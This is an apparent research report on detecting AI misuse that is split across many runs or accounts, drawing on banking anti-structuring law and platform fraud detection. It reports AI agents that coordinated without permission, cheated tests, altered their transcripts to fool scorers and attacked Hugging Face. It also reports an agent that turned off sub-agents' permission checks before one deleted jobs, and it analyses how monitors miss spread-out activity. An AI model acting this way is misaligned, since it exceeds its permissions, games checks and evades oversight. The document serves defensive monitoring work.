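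The base rate of attackers also made detection easier. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, and the software company's monitor from the earlier examples (37% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate per run) had read every run. It would have flagged about 260 of the 700 attackers and 290 of the other agents, so nearly half of its flags would have been correct. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how much easier this case was than searching for one harmful run in 100,000.

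Some important facts appeared only across runs. METR found that one agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all work assignments between agents. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on the test but would give the group useful information. In a single record, the result might look like an ordinary crash or a failed task.

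Participation was also far from independent. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it started quickly joined in. A developer who had sampled the same agents a day earlier would have found them cheating on a test but might not have foreseen hundreds of them attacking another company.

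OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the judgement with hindsight. It tuned the monitors to detect this kind of behaviour for its review of past runs, and it doesn't say how many harmless runs they would have flagged. An earlier alert might not have prevented the attack anyway, since staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks beforehand. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

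METR's investigation does not settle these questions because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts, the record of the agent's actions had been altered, apparently always as a small test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders or monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because monitors that read transcripts depend on their accuracy.

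### People who divide work and agents that join forces

Human organisers ran the copying and espionage campaigns and did not need to tell the model their aim. Because they kept the plan to themselves, reading the model's reasoning more closely would often have revealed little. But they left other traces, such as payment details, network addresses and unusual patterns of use. At OpenAI, the agents formed and shared the plan, so the evidence was in their reasoning and messages. Linking the runs was also much easier, because OpenAI had launched them all and knew which test each belonged to.

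The agents were also less secretive towards people than a determined attacker would be. METR found that in the cases it saw, when agents considered altering their records, the aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. A monitor that performed well on these runs might therefore do much worse against agents that try to hide from it, which is the situation a control evaluation is meant to represent.

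The two kinds of campaign also grow differently. An organisation that copies a model needs accounts and money, and can plan the size of its campaign in advance. OpenAI's agents recruited one another. More than 50 had joined within hours of the first message on their main channel, and others joined as OpenAI launched more runs. OpenAI believes that the agents' unprompted habit of contacting one another spread from exercises in which it had trained models to work together, and that later training reinforced it.

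The behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across separate test runs, though this case seems to have been less serious. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the July intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind by the company's models. The few cases known so far all come from tests or training, and they don't show how often agents in ordinary use coordinate without permission.

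OpenAI's account describes some agents that refused to take part and others that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson, whose account was published the same day, wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the others. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

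This makes it harder to say which runs belong to the campaign. When people divide up an attack, every run that serves it is part of the campaign from the start, even if it looks innocent. At OpenAI, each run began as a legitimate attempt at a test, and some became part of an attack days later. About 500 other agents exchanged messages with the group but did not join the intrusion. If a monitor had flagged 350 of the roughly 700 attackers and no other agents, it would have caught 50% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only 29% of those that took part in the forbidden communication.

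## How have banks and online platforms dealt with activity split below a threshold?

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly moving money through banks. Under the act and its regulations, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The threshold is public, so a customer with $11,000 can try to avoid a report by making two smaller deposits. Much of the later law on cash reports deals with this tactic.

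### Adding deposits together

Under *Aggregation*, a section of the federal regulations (eCFR, as of August 2026), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Transactions at all of its domestic branches count toward the total. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, and the bank knows this, it must report $11,000.

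A bank that links two deposits of $5,500 can add them to get exactly $11,000, so splitting the money hides nothing from it. Almost all the difficulty in cash reporting is in linking the deposits. Monitor scores are much harder to combine, because adding them recovers only part of the evidence.

A bank can link deposits by who makes them or by who benefits. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives currency transaction reports, gives an example in its 2012 guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership*. Someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. The bank must file a report if it knows that the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to different parties.

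Transactions are harder to link when they are split among companies, because FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can reject that presumption if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or if one company repeatedly pays another's expenses. From then on, the bank adds their transactions together. FinCEN warns that no rule covers every case.

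AI runs can also be linked either by the account that sends the request, which resembles the person at the counter, or by whoever uses the answer, who resembles the beneficiary. In the copying campaigns, some accounts carried requests from several labs, so the two methods would have grouped the runs differently.

Whether a bank must add deposits together depends on what it knows. The rule for casinos, reproduced by the legal information site FindLaw, defines knowledge more fully. A casino counts as knowing about a set of transactions if any employee learns of them at work, including by examining the casino's records. By that standard, OpenAI would have known about its agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because some employees had seen them.

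The rule's fixed period is a weakness. Deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday are not combined into a reportable transaction, whereas a cumulative sum would carry Monday's evidence forward. Other parts of the law cover longer patterns.

### Making the splitting itself a crime

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means dividing them to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The money can be legal. The crime depends on why the person divided the transactions, which a list of deposits does not record.

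*Ratzlaf v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1994, concerned a gambler who split a payment to avoid bank reports. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and was given a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank.

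Ratzlaf admitted dividing the money to avoid the reports. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that the government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew the splitting was illegal. It rejected the government's argument that such splitting is so obviously wrong that nobody would do it innocently.

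After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to *Structuring*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. People with earlier convictions also went back to court. Congress responded within the year by removing "willfully" from the requirements for this offence. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

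Nobody disputed that Ratzlaf had split the transactions, and the government never claimed that the cash came from a crime. Splitting an activity is therefore not evidence that the activity as a whole is harmful. An AI developer could forbid customers from splitting work to evade its monitors, as Congress did with cash transactions. But it would still have to distinguish evasion from ordinary reasons for using many runs, such as speed or a model's limited context window.

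In this case, each bank saw only one purchase below the threshold, so none could have added up the purchases from its own records. An AI developer has the same problem when a customer uses several developers' models, as the dating-app studio did.

### Suspicious-activity reports and innocent customers

Banks also file suspicious-activity reports, which depend on judgement instead of the $10,000 threshold. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains that a bank must file one if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are designed to evade the reporting rules. The transactions don't have to take place on the same day. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, notes in *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* that banks should be able to detect splitting across several days or institutions.

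This flexibility makes the reports harder to avoid, but it also means that some reports are about people who have done nothing wrong. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, a shopkeeper brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears that reports of larger deposits would attract a tax audit. Since 1994, her intent to avoid the reports has been enough to make the deposits a crime. But a shop that takes in $9,500 every few days and deposits it would leave the same record. No statistical test of the amounts could tell the two shops apart, so a bank would need other information, such as the shop's sales.

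The Court also mentioned people who keep their deposits small because they fear burglary or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. In one case it cited, the government tried to confiscate a cash gift from an elderly woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars at home. The recipient had deposited the gift in several parts. An appeals court overturned a judgment for the government because a jury might have believed the recipient's explanations, which included protecting the woman's privacy and avoiding burglars.

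Mistakes can be expensive for the customer. In October 2014, The New York Times reported that the US Internal Revenue Service was seizing bank accounts on suspicion alone. Recovering the money might cost an innocent owner $20,000 or more in legal proceedings, so contesting a smaller seizure would be pointless. After the reports, the agency narrowed its practice.

Regulators have since tried to reduce the number of weak reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other agencies issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that, under this guidance, a transaction close to $10,000 is not suspicious merely because of its size. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* adds that a bank does not have to do a separate manual review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. According to the firm,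 a Treasury under secretary had said it was inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

In September 2026, the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That month, Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) described a stricter rule that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. Both changes would make the threshold depend on risk. An AI developer could likewise set a stricter threshold for new accounts, although a long history would be less reassuring if attackers could steal or buy established accounts.

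### Counting payments instead of adding them up

Since January 2024, an EU rule against tax fraud in online trade has required payment providers to report details of any payee who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a calendar quarter. The rule counts payments regardless of their size, so a seller who receives 26 payments of €5 is above the limit.

Dividing a sum into smaller payments makes a payee more visible under this rule because it increases the count, whereas under a threshold on single amounts it makes each payment less visible. But a high count is not evidence of wrongdoing, since any successful online shop will pass 25 payments. Tax authorities can compare the reports with what the seller has declared. The reports go into a central EU database, which can combine information about one payee from several providers. The count still depends on linking accounts to the same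 payee, and a provider that knows a payee has several account identifiers must count their payments together.

A similar rule for AI runs would work as a trigger for keeping or comparing records, but not as an alarm. The first copying campaigns had about 700 exchanges per account, so a threshold of 25 would have caught most of their traffic, but it would also have flagged nearly every regular customer.

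### Accounts that act in step

Online platforms often can't rely on identities, so some look for links in behaviour. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that Facebook used to find dishonest Likes. A Like was a user's public endorsement of an organisation's Page. Sellers of Likes needed many accounts to endorse the same Pages, and because accounts were hard to obtain, they reused the same accounts for many customers.

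CopyCatch searches for at least n accounts that all Liked the same set of at least m Pages at about the same times. Each Page has its own time window, so accounts that all Liked one Page in the same week of January and another in the same week of July would still match on both. Another setting allows an account to miss a few of the Pages.

Finding every such group exactly would take too long on a large network, so the method starts from thousands of randomly chosen Likes. For each one, it collects the accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time and checks which other Pages they have in common. It then adjusts the Pages and time windows to fit the group better, and repeats this a few times.

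Searching unlinked monitor scores for the most suspicious set of runs fails because high scores often occur by chance. But a Like is tied to a particular Page and time, so accounts very rarely match repeatedly by chance. Suppose one user in 10,000 Likes a given Page in a given week. If Likes were independent, the chance that a particular user would match five such Pages and weeks would be one in 10^20. Real users share interests, so some matches will be innocent, but 20 accounts with the same five matches would still be remarkable.

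Beutel and colleagues also calculated how much the method could limit an attacker. Their example used limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, because Facebook kept its real settings secret. With 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages, an unmonitored attacker could add 100,000 Likes at once. If CopyCatch found every group above the limits, an attacker who took the Pages one after another could add only 5,824 Likes quickly and would have to spread any others over time. The researchers could not calculate the limit for the best possible attack because it depends on an old graph theory problem that was unsolved at the time.

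They tested the method on an artificial network of 410 million links with 20 planted attacks. One search found nearly all the accounts in the larger attacks and wrongly flagged nobody, but it had trouble with attacks that only just reached the size limits. On Facebook's own data, they ran the search 20 times on 3.3 billion Likes. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts each run found were new. This suggests the method had found most of the groups that matched its definition, but not that the definition covered most dishonest Likes.

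The researchers then examined 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had flagged in February 2013, and concluded that all of them had produced Likes deceptively. With a sample this small, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no innocent groups even if 13% of the flagged groups were innocent.

Five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts, thirteen involved malicious browser extensions, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most groups were therefore made up of real people's accounts, and the owners might not have known what was happening. Facebook removed part of each account's Likes from the previous month and blocked it from Liking Pages for the next month. Wrongly penalizing a user this way would have done far less harm than wrongly seizing a bank account.

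### Unusually dense groups

Fake accounts can also hide among ordinary users by endorsing popular people or products. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed a detection method, *FRAUDAR*, that this camouflage does not weaken. It ignores timing and looks for groups of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them, such as product reviews or Twitter follows.

The score of a group is:

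(total weight of the links inside the group) / (number of accounts and targets in the group)

A link to a target with d links has a weight of 1 / log(d + 5), so links to very popular targets count for less. FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the total weight. It keeps the highest-scoring group found along the way.

If a fake account adds links to honest targets, the fraudulent group's score doesn't fall, because those links lie outside the group and don't change the weights inside it. The same is true of a real person's account whose ordinary activity provides the camouflage.

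Hooi and colleagues proved that the group FRAUDAR returns always has at least half the highest score of any group in the network. They used this to derive a limit on the number of fraudulent links, assuming that such links make up at least a certain share of the links each paying customer receives.

In one calculation for reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor, a group of 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products could stay hidden only if fewer than 2% of the possible account-product pairs had a review. That is fewer than one fake review per product on average.

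The limit depends on how ordinary users behave. If honest accounts form dense groups, a fraudulent group can be fairly dense without having the highest score. Of the four networks the researchers compared, TripAdvisor had the strictest limit and Amazon the loosest.

To test FRAUDAR, the researchers added 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to a part of the Amazon data with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that are flagged. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95, with and without camouflage, once the fraudulent group contained at least 4% of its possible links, or eight fraudulent reviews per fake user.

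The researchers also applied FRAUDAR to a record of 1.47 billion follows among 41.7 million Twitter users in 2009. It found a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts that they followed, with 68% of all possible links between them. The researchers randomly sampled 125 accounts from each side and mixed them with accounts from outside the group. The labellers looked only at profiles and tweets and did not know which accounts came from the group.

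| Accounts | Labelled fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the group | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the group | 40% |
| Outside accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Random outside accounts | 12% |

Of the sampled followers, 41% had also advertised one of two services for gaining followers, as had 26% of the accounts they followed and hardly any of the outside accounts. The group as a whole was clearly unusual, but 43% of the followers and 60% of the followed accounts showed no independent sign of fraud when labeled. Some of these may have been fraudulent without obvious signs, and others may have been ordinary users. The result is a good reason to investigate the group, but it is much weaker evidence against any one member.

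FRAUDAR's guarantee against camouflage does not cover every change in behaviour. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found that FRAUDAR is less effective when members of a group synchronize their actions less closely.

### How far the comparison applies to AI runs

A bank can use legal names, company registrations and addresses to decide whether two customers are really one, and courts have spent decades deciding difficult cases. An AI developer, however, may have only an account, a payment method and a network address. The bank rules apply much better to a developer's internal use of its own models, where it can link runs without identifying anyone, as OpenAI can.

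AI developers usually have much fuller records than banks. A bank can see that a customer deposited $9,500 but not why, whereas a developer that keeps its records can read the request, the model's actions and often its reasoning. These records might reveal a user's purpose, which prosecutors had to prove in structuring cases. They are less useful when human organisers keep the purpose to themselves, as they did in the espionage campaign.

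CopyCatch and FRAUDAR also need an equivalent of the Page or product. In AI records, this could be a code repository, an outside computer or an unusual kind of request that appears under many accounts. The approach would suit the copying campaigns because they repeated prompts. The tasks in the espionage campaign differed, but the approach might still work if an overseer grouped runs by the organisation they targeted. If every run in a campaign worked on a different object for a different stated reason, neither method would have repeated links to find.

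Another difficulty is that much harmless AI work is coordinated by design. On Facebook, it was very unusual for many people to Like the same set of Pages at the same times. But a coding product may start ten workers on one repository within seconds, and a company may run the same set of checks every night. A direct copy of CopyCatch would flag many of these groups. An overseer could avoid some false alarms by treating all runs from one customer as a single account and looking for coordination between customers who appear unrelated. This would miss a campaign inside one account, but the overseer could look for that by pooling the account's scores.

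The variety of AI work also makes it risky to assume that a detector will perform as well elsewhere as it did in its first test. *CAMERA* (2026), a study of fraud detection that combines text with links between accounts, found that several methods that did well on Reddit data did poorly on Instagram data. It also found that malicious intent hidden in ordinary-looking text was much harder to identify than the artificial anomalies in many test sets. Fraudulent accounts on one platform tend to have similar aims, whereas runs of a general-purpose model may involve tasks as different as preparing tax returns and analyzing malware.

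This is harder to check because few cases are known. Facebook could investigate 22 flagged groups from a single month, but AI developers have described only a few campaigns in detail. A confirmed case can still help find others. Google has searched YouTube for accounts that behaved like known fake ones, and manual reviewers confirmed 98% of the results among comments. An AI developer could similarly start from a confirmed harmful run and look for others that share its rarer features, although it would find only campaigns that resemble those it already knows.

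## Which monitoring designs keep working when activity is spread out?

A developer can look for campaigns in four ways. It can compare each run's score with a threshold, keep a running total for each account or operator, group similar runs from different accounts, or watch the resources that runs share, such as networks and code repositories. It can also limit what runs can do, which reduces the damage even if nobody notices the campaign. Any method that looks across runs needs records, so what the developer stores limits which methods it can use.

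### What has to be recorded

A per-run monitor can score a run, compare the score with a threshold and discard everything. To add up scores across runs, the overseer has to keep every score, even the low ones, with its time and account. Grouping similar runs also requires keeping their content or a summary of it. To trace a campaign through a shared resource, the overseer needs to know which run used which file, credential or outside computer. If agents can start other agents or send them messages, the records should show those links too.

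Developers monitor only some of their internal AI use. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the new agents, so staff learned of the deletion only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record that could confirm this.

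The records should also show whether the monitors were running. When Anthropic's biological safeguards were off for eleven months on its human-feedback platforms, the setting that disabled them also stopped flags from being logged. Anyone who looked only at the flags could have mistaken the gap for a lack of harmful activity. Anthropic could search the traffic afterwards because it had kept transcripts.

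### The dispute over keeping data for 30 days

Many businesses use AI models with zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Its examples include state espionage and data extortion. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

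By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Data retention can also protect customers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic saw attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time.

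Customers in regulated industries still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many of them work under strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If another company stores their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and change contracts. Access controls at Anthropic do not remove these obligations. A firm that has promised its clients that no AI developer will keep their data would break that promise even if nobody read the data.

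Anthropic had expected resistance to its data retention requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the risk report in which Anthropic called the requirement essential but warned of real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the requirement prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

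OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system that searches for patterns across related interactions. Axios reports an example in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

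In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use two of the affected models without data retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it entered public beta in November. Anthropic presents it as an option for organisations that find it hard to accept its standard retention policy.

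The two companies therefore agree that an overseer has to compare requests over time, and the choice is now mainly about who holds the data and who investigates. Under Anthropic's system, automated monitors examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. This works well when someone steals an access key, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It works less well when the customer is running the campaign, as the dating-app studio was, because the flag goes to the wrongdoer. OpenAI can use its alerts to decide whether to act against a customer, but its staff can't read the conversations to check an alert unless the customer shares them. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

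Separate storage also makes it harder to link runs across customers. Pogorelec notes that when customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. A campaign that used accounts on both services would leave part of its record with each provider. To link the runs, someone would have to compare the two parts, or at least the features of the runs that the providers could share without revealing the content.

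### Thresholds and running totals

Per-run thresholds remain useful because they require the least knowledge. The overseer needs only the run and a good idea of how harmless runs score. However, a monitor has to read every run, and the method takes reviewers' time. Per-run thresholds were the usual safeguard for customers with zero data retention because they don't require stored conversations. They work when some step of the campaign looks suspicious on its own, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but are much weaker against a campaign like the 2025 espionage operation.

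Keeping a running total of the monitor's scores takes little extra computation, because the monitor has already produced them. But the overseer has to decide what each total should cover, such as a single session or everything one operator does. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A total for the operator could have included all of this history, most of which would have been lost if the total had restarted with each session.

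Developers say such histories are valuable but have not published detection rates for them. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that "anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", as quoted in The Stack. His claim is consistent with the earlier calculations on adding up weak scores from linked runs.

The length of the record limits how much adding up scores can improve detection. Suppose each harmful run has the same weak signal as in those calculations, and the overseer accepts false flags on 1% of harmless groups. If an attacker does one run a day and nothing else, the overseer detects the attack about 66% of the time from 30 days of scores. If the attacker does one run every three days, those 30 days contain only ten runs, and the detection rate falls to about 23%. The overseer would need 90 days of scores to get back to 66%.

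A developer could keep those scores for longer than the conversations. A cumulative sum requires even less data, only one number per account. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data isn't enough. That is clearly true if the overseer wants to group runs by content, rescore old runs with a better monitor or investigate a flag. It is less clear for cumulative sums, which could preserve some evidence without any text. The sums would still reveal something about a customer, and a high sum would be hard to investigate once the conversations were gone.

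Account totals are also misleading when an account does not correspond to one operator. If a thief uses a customer's key, the overseer should compare the account's recent runs with earlier ones and treat a sudden change as a reason to contact the customer, not as proof of the customer's wrongdoing. If one operator controls many accounts, the overseer has to link them before adding up their runs. After the first copying campaigns, Anthropic built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent accounts had often exploited. Stricter verification makes each extra account harder to get, so an attacker may have to use each one for more runs, which leaves more evidence in each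 account.

### Identities for agents

An account can be too broad or too narrow a unit to monitor. One customer may run hundreds of agents for unrelated purposes, and one agent may use several outside services under different access keys. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed a version in which each instance, such as a single chat session, has its own ID. The ID can carry information such as past incidents and any other instances that this one has started.

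Linking each instance to the ones it starts would be especially useful for finding campaigns. If an agent starts ten workers and each starts five more, the job has 61 runs. An overseer could group them all at once if every ID pointed back to the first agent. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and the instance creates many others that each target one person.

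An outside party can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it, its claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the instance that presents it. Digital signatures and encrypted connections address part of this, but the party also has to trust the author. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties, so that, for example, only government authorities could see a user's identity. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs instead of shutting them out.

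Progress on standards has been uneven. *AIP* (2026) examines two common protocols, one that connects agents to tools and another that lets agents work together. It finds that when one agent delegates a task to another, neither protocol has a mechanism that verifies the first agent's authority, limits what the second can do or records the delegation for a later audit. *AI Identity* (2026) reviews a wider set of standards and concludes that methods for verifying an agent's identity are the most mature, while no standard addresses chains of several delegations. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

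Even a complete record of which agent started which would miss some campaigns. The IDs of OpenAI's agents would have led back to the same test but would not have shown which agents attacked Hugging Face, so the overseer would also have needed a record of their messages. Human organisers with many accounts could start each run independently, so the runs would have no common ancestor. IDs would link those runs only if they reliably identified the person or organisation behind them.

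### Grouping similar runs

Runs that can't be linked by account or identity may still be linked by their content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in large numbers of conversations. A model first summarises some attribute of each conversation, such as the task that the user requested. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups similar embeddings into clusters. Finally, a model writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

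Clio uncovered several campaigns on Claude's consumer service. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to generate sexual role-play. Clio also flagged accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings instead of exact wording, it found some groups that a simple text search would have missed.

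Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a million would cost about $490 at the same rate. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but the test doesn't measure how often a cluster contains a harmful campaign. Tamkin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for suspicious clusters.

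For that reason, Anthropic bans accounts in a suspicious cluster only after authorised staff have read conversations and investigated. Clio is also unsuited to detecting rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and it can miss harm that someone has split across different developers' models. Like online platforms' methods, it works better on repetitive campaigns than on varied ones.

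Grouping can also improve a per-run monitor. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning the conversations in each cluster were, and compared these ratings with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the cluster. The correlation was 0.71. The comparison showed that the classifiers flagged some harmless clusters too often, including job-application advice, security-related programming questions, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. An overseer could use such comparisons to set a separate baseline for each kind of work, which would reduce the shared errors that make running totals unreliable.

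### Summaries that hide individual conversations

Clio's privacy rules depend on what it is used for. General research on how people use Claude has four protections. The model leaves private information out of the conversation summaries, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private information out of the cluster descriptions, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions.

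These protections would hide many campaigns. Dropping small clusters removes any campaign that uses only a few accounts, and investigators can't tell whom to investigate from a description that names no accounts. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it therefore removes the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. This version still reduces how many conversations people have to read, but it lacks the anonymity of the research version.

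Even the research version has no formal guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. They showed that an outsider who could add conversations to the data could sometimes make the published descriptions reveal another user's medical history. Knowing only the user's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed a larger collection.

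Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Anthropic (2026) later reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups studied how Claude is used through the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who adds conversations to the data. The two findings are compatible because they concern attackers with different abilities, but an attacker who can add conversations matters if descriptions are public and accounts are easy to create.

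In the pilot, the researchers saw only categories and the share of conversations in each, so nobody could check the categories against the conversations. They had first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. An overseer with only such summaries would have the same trouble confirming that a suspicious cluster was a campaign.

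Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer stronger protection through differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. In its simplest form, the rule compares two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. For any possible set of outputs S, a system M must satisfy:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

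The number ε controls the strength of the protection. If ε is close to zero, the published result is almost equally likely with or without the conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has used the system on real requests for AI-generated images, and that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those from a method without this guarantee.

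The same inequality limits what an overseer can detect. With ε = 1, an alarm that relies only on the published summaries and has a 1% false-alarm rate for harmless collections can detect the addition of one harmful conversation at most e × 1%, or 2.7%, of the time. For three harmful conversations the limit is e³ × 1%, or about 20%, and for five it exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts detection. A large campaign could therefore appear as a trend, but the privacy guarantee would protect a very small one as much as it protects an innocent user. The developer would need another source of data without that guarantee to find the accounts behind the trend.

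### Watching shared resources

Runs that look different and come from separate accounts may still use the same stolen password, change the same code repository or contact the same outside computer. An overseer can watch for this overlap in records of network traffic, logins and file changes, even if no monitor has read the runs.

This kind of monitoring produced the correct alert that OpenAI received two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's deleted jobs are weaker evidence for this design, because the change to the cluster was visible only after the damage. An alert about an unusual number of deletions might have limited the damage, but only if it came in time for someone to intervene.

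The overseer needs to know what normal use of a resource looks like and be able to trace activity on it back to the runs responsible. Network addresses may not reliably identify an instance, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out, so each login or file change should carry the run's ID where possible.

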